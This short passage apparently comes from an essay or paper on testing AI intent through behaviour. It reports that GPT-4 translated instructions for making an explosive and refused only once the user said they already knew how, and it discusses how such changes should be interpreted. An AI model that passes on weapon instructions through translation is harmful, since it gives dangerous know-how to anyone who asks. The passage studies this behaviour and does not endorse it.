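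Even then, a change in behaviour would need careful interpretation. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably alerted the model to what it was translating, but the behavioural test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. In the shop, the experimenters would have to hold sales steady without giving the agent any other reason to change its behaviour.
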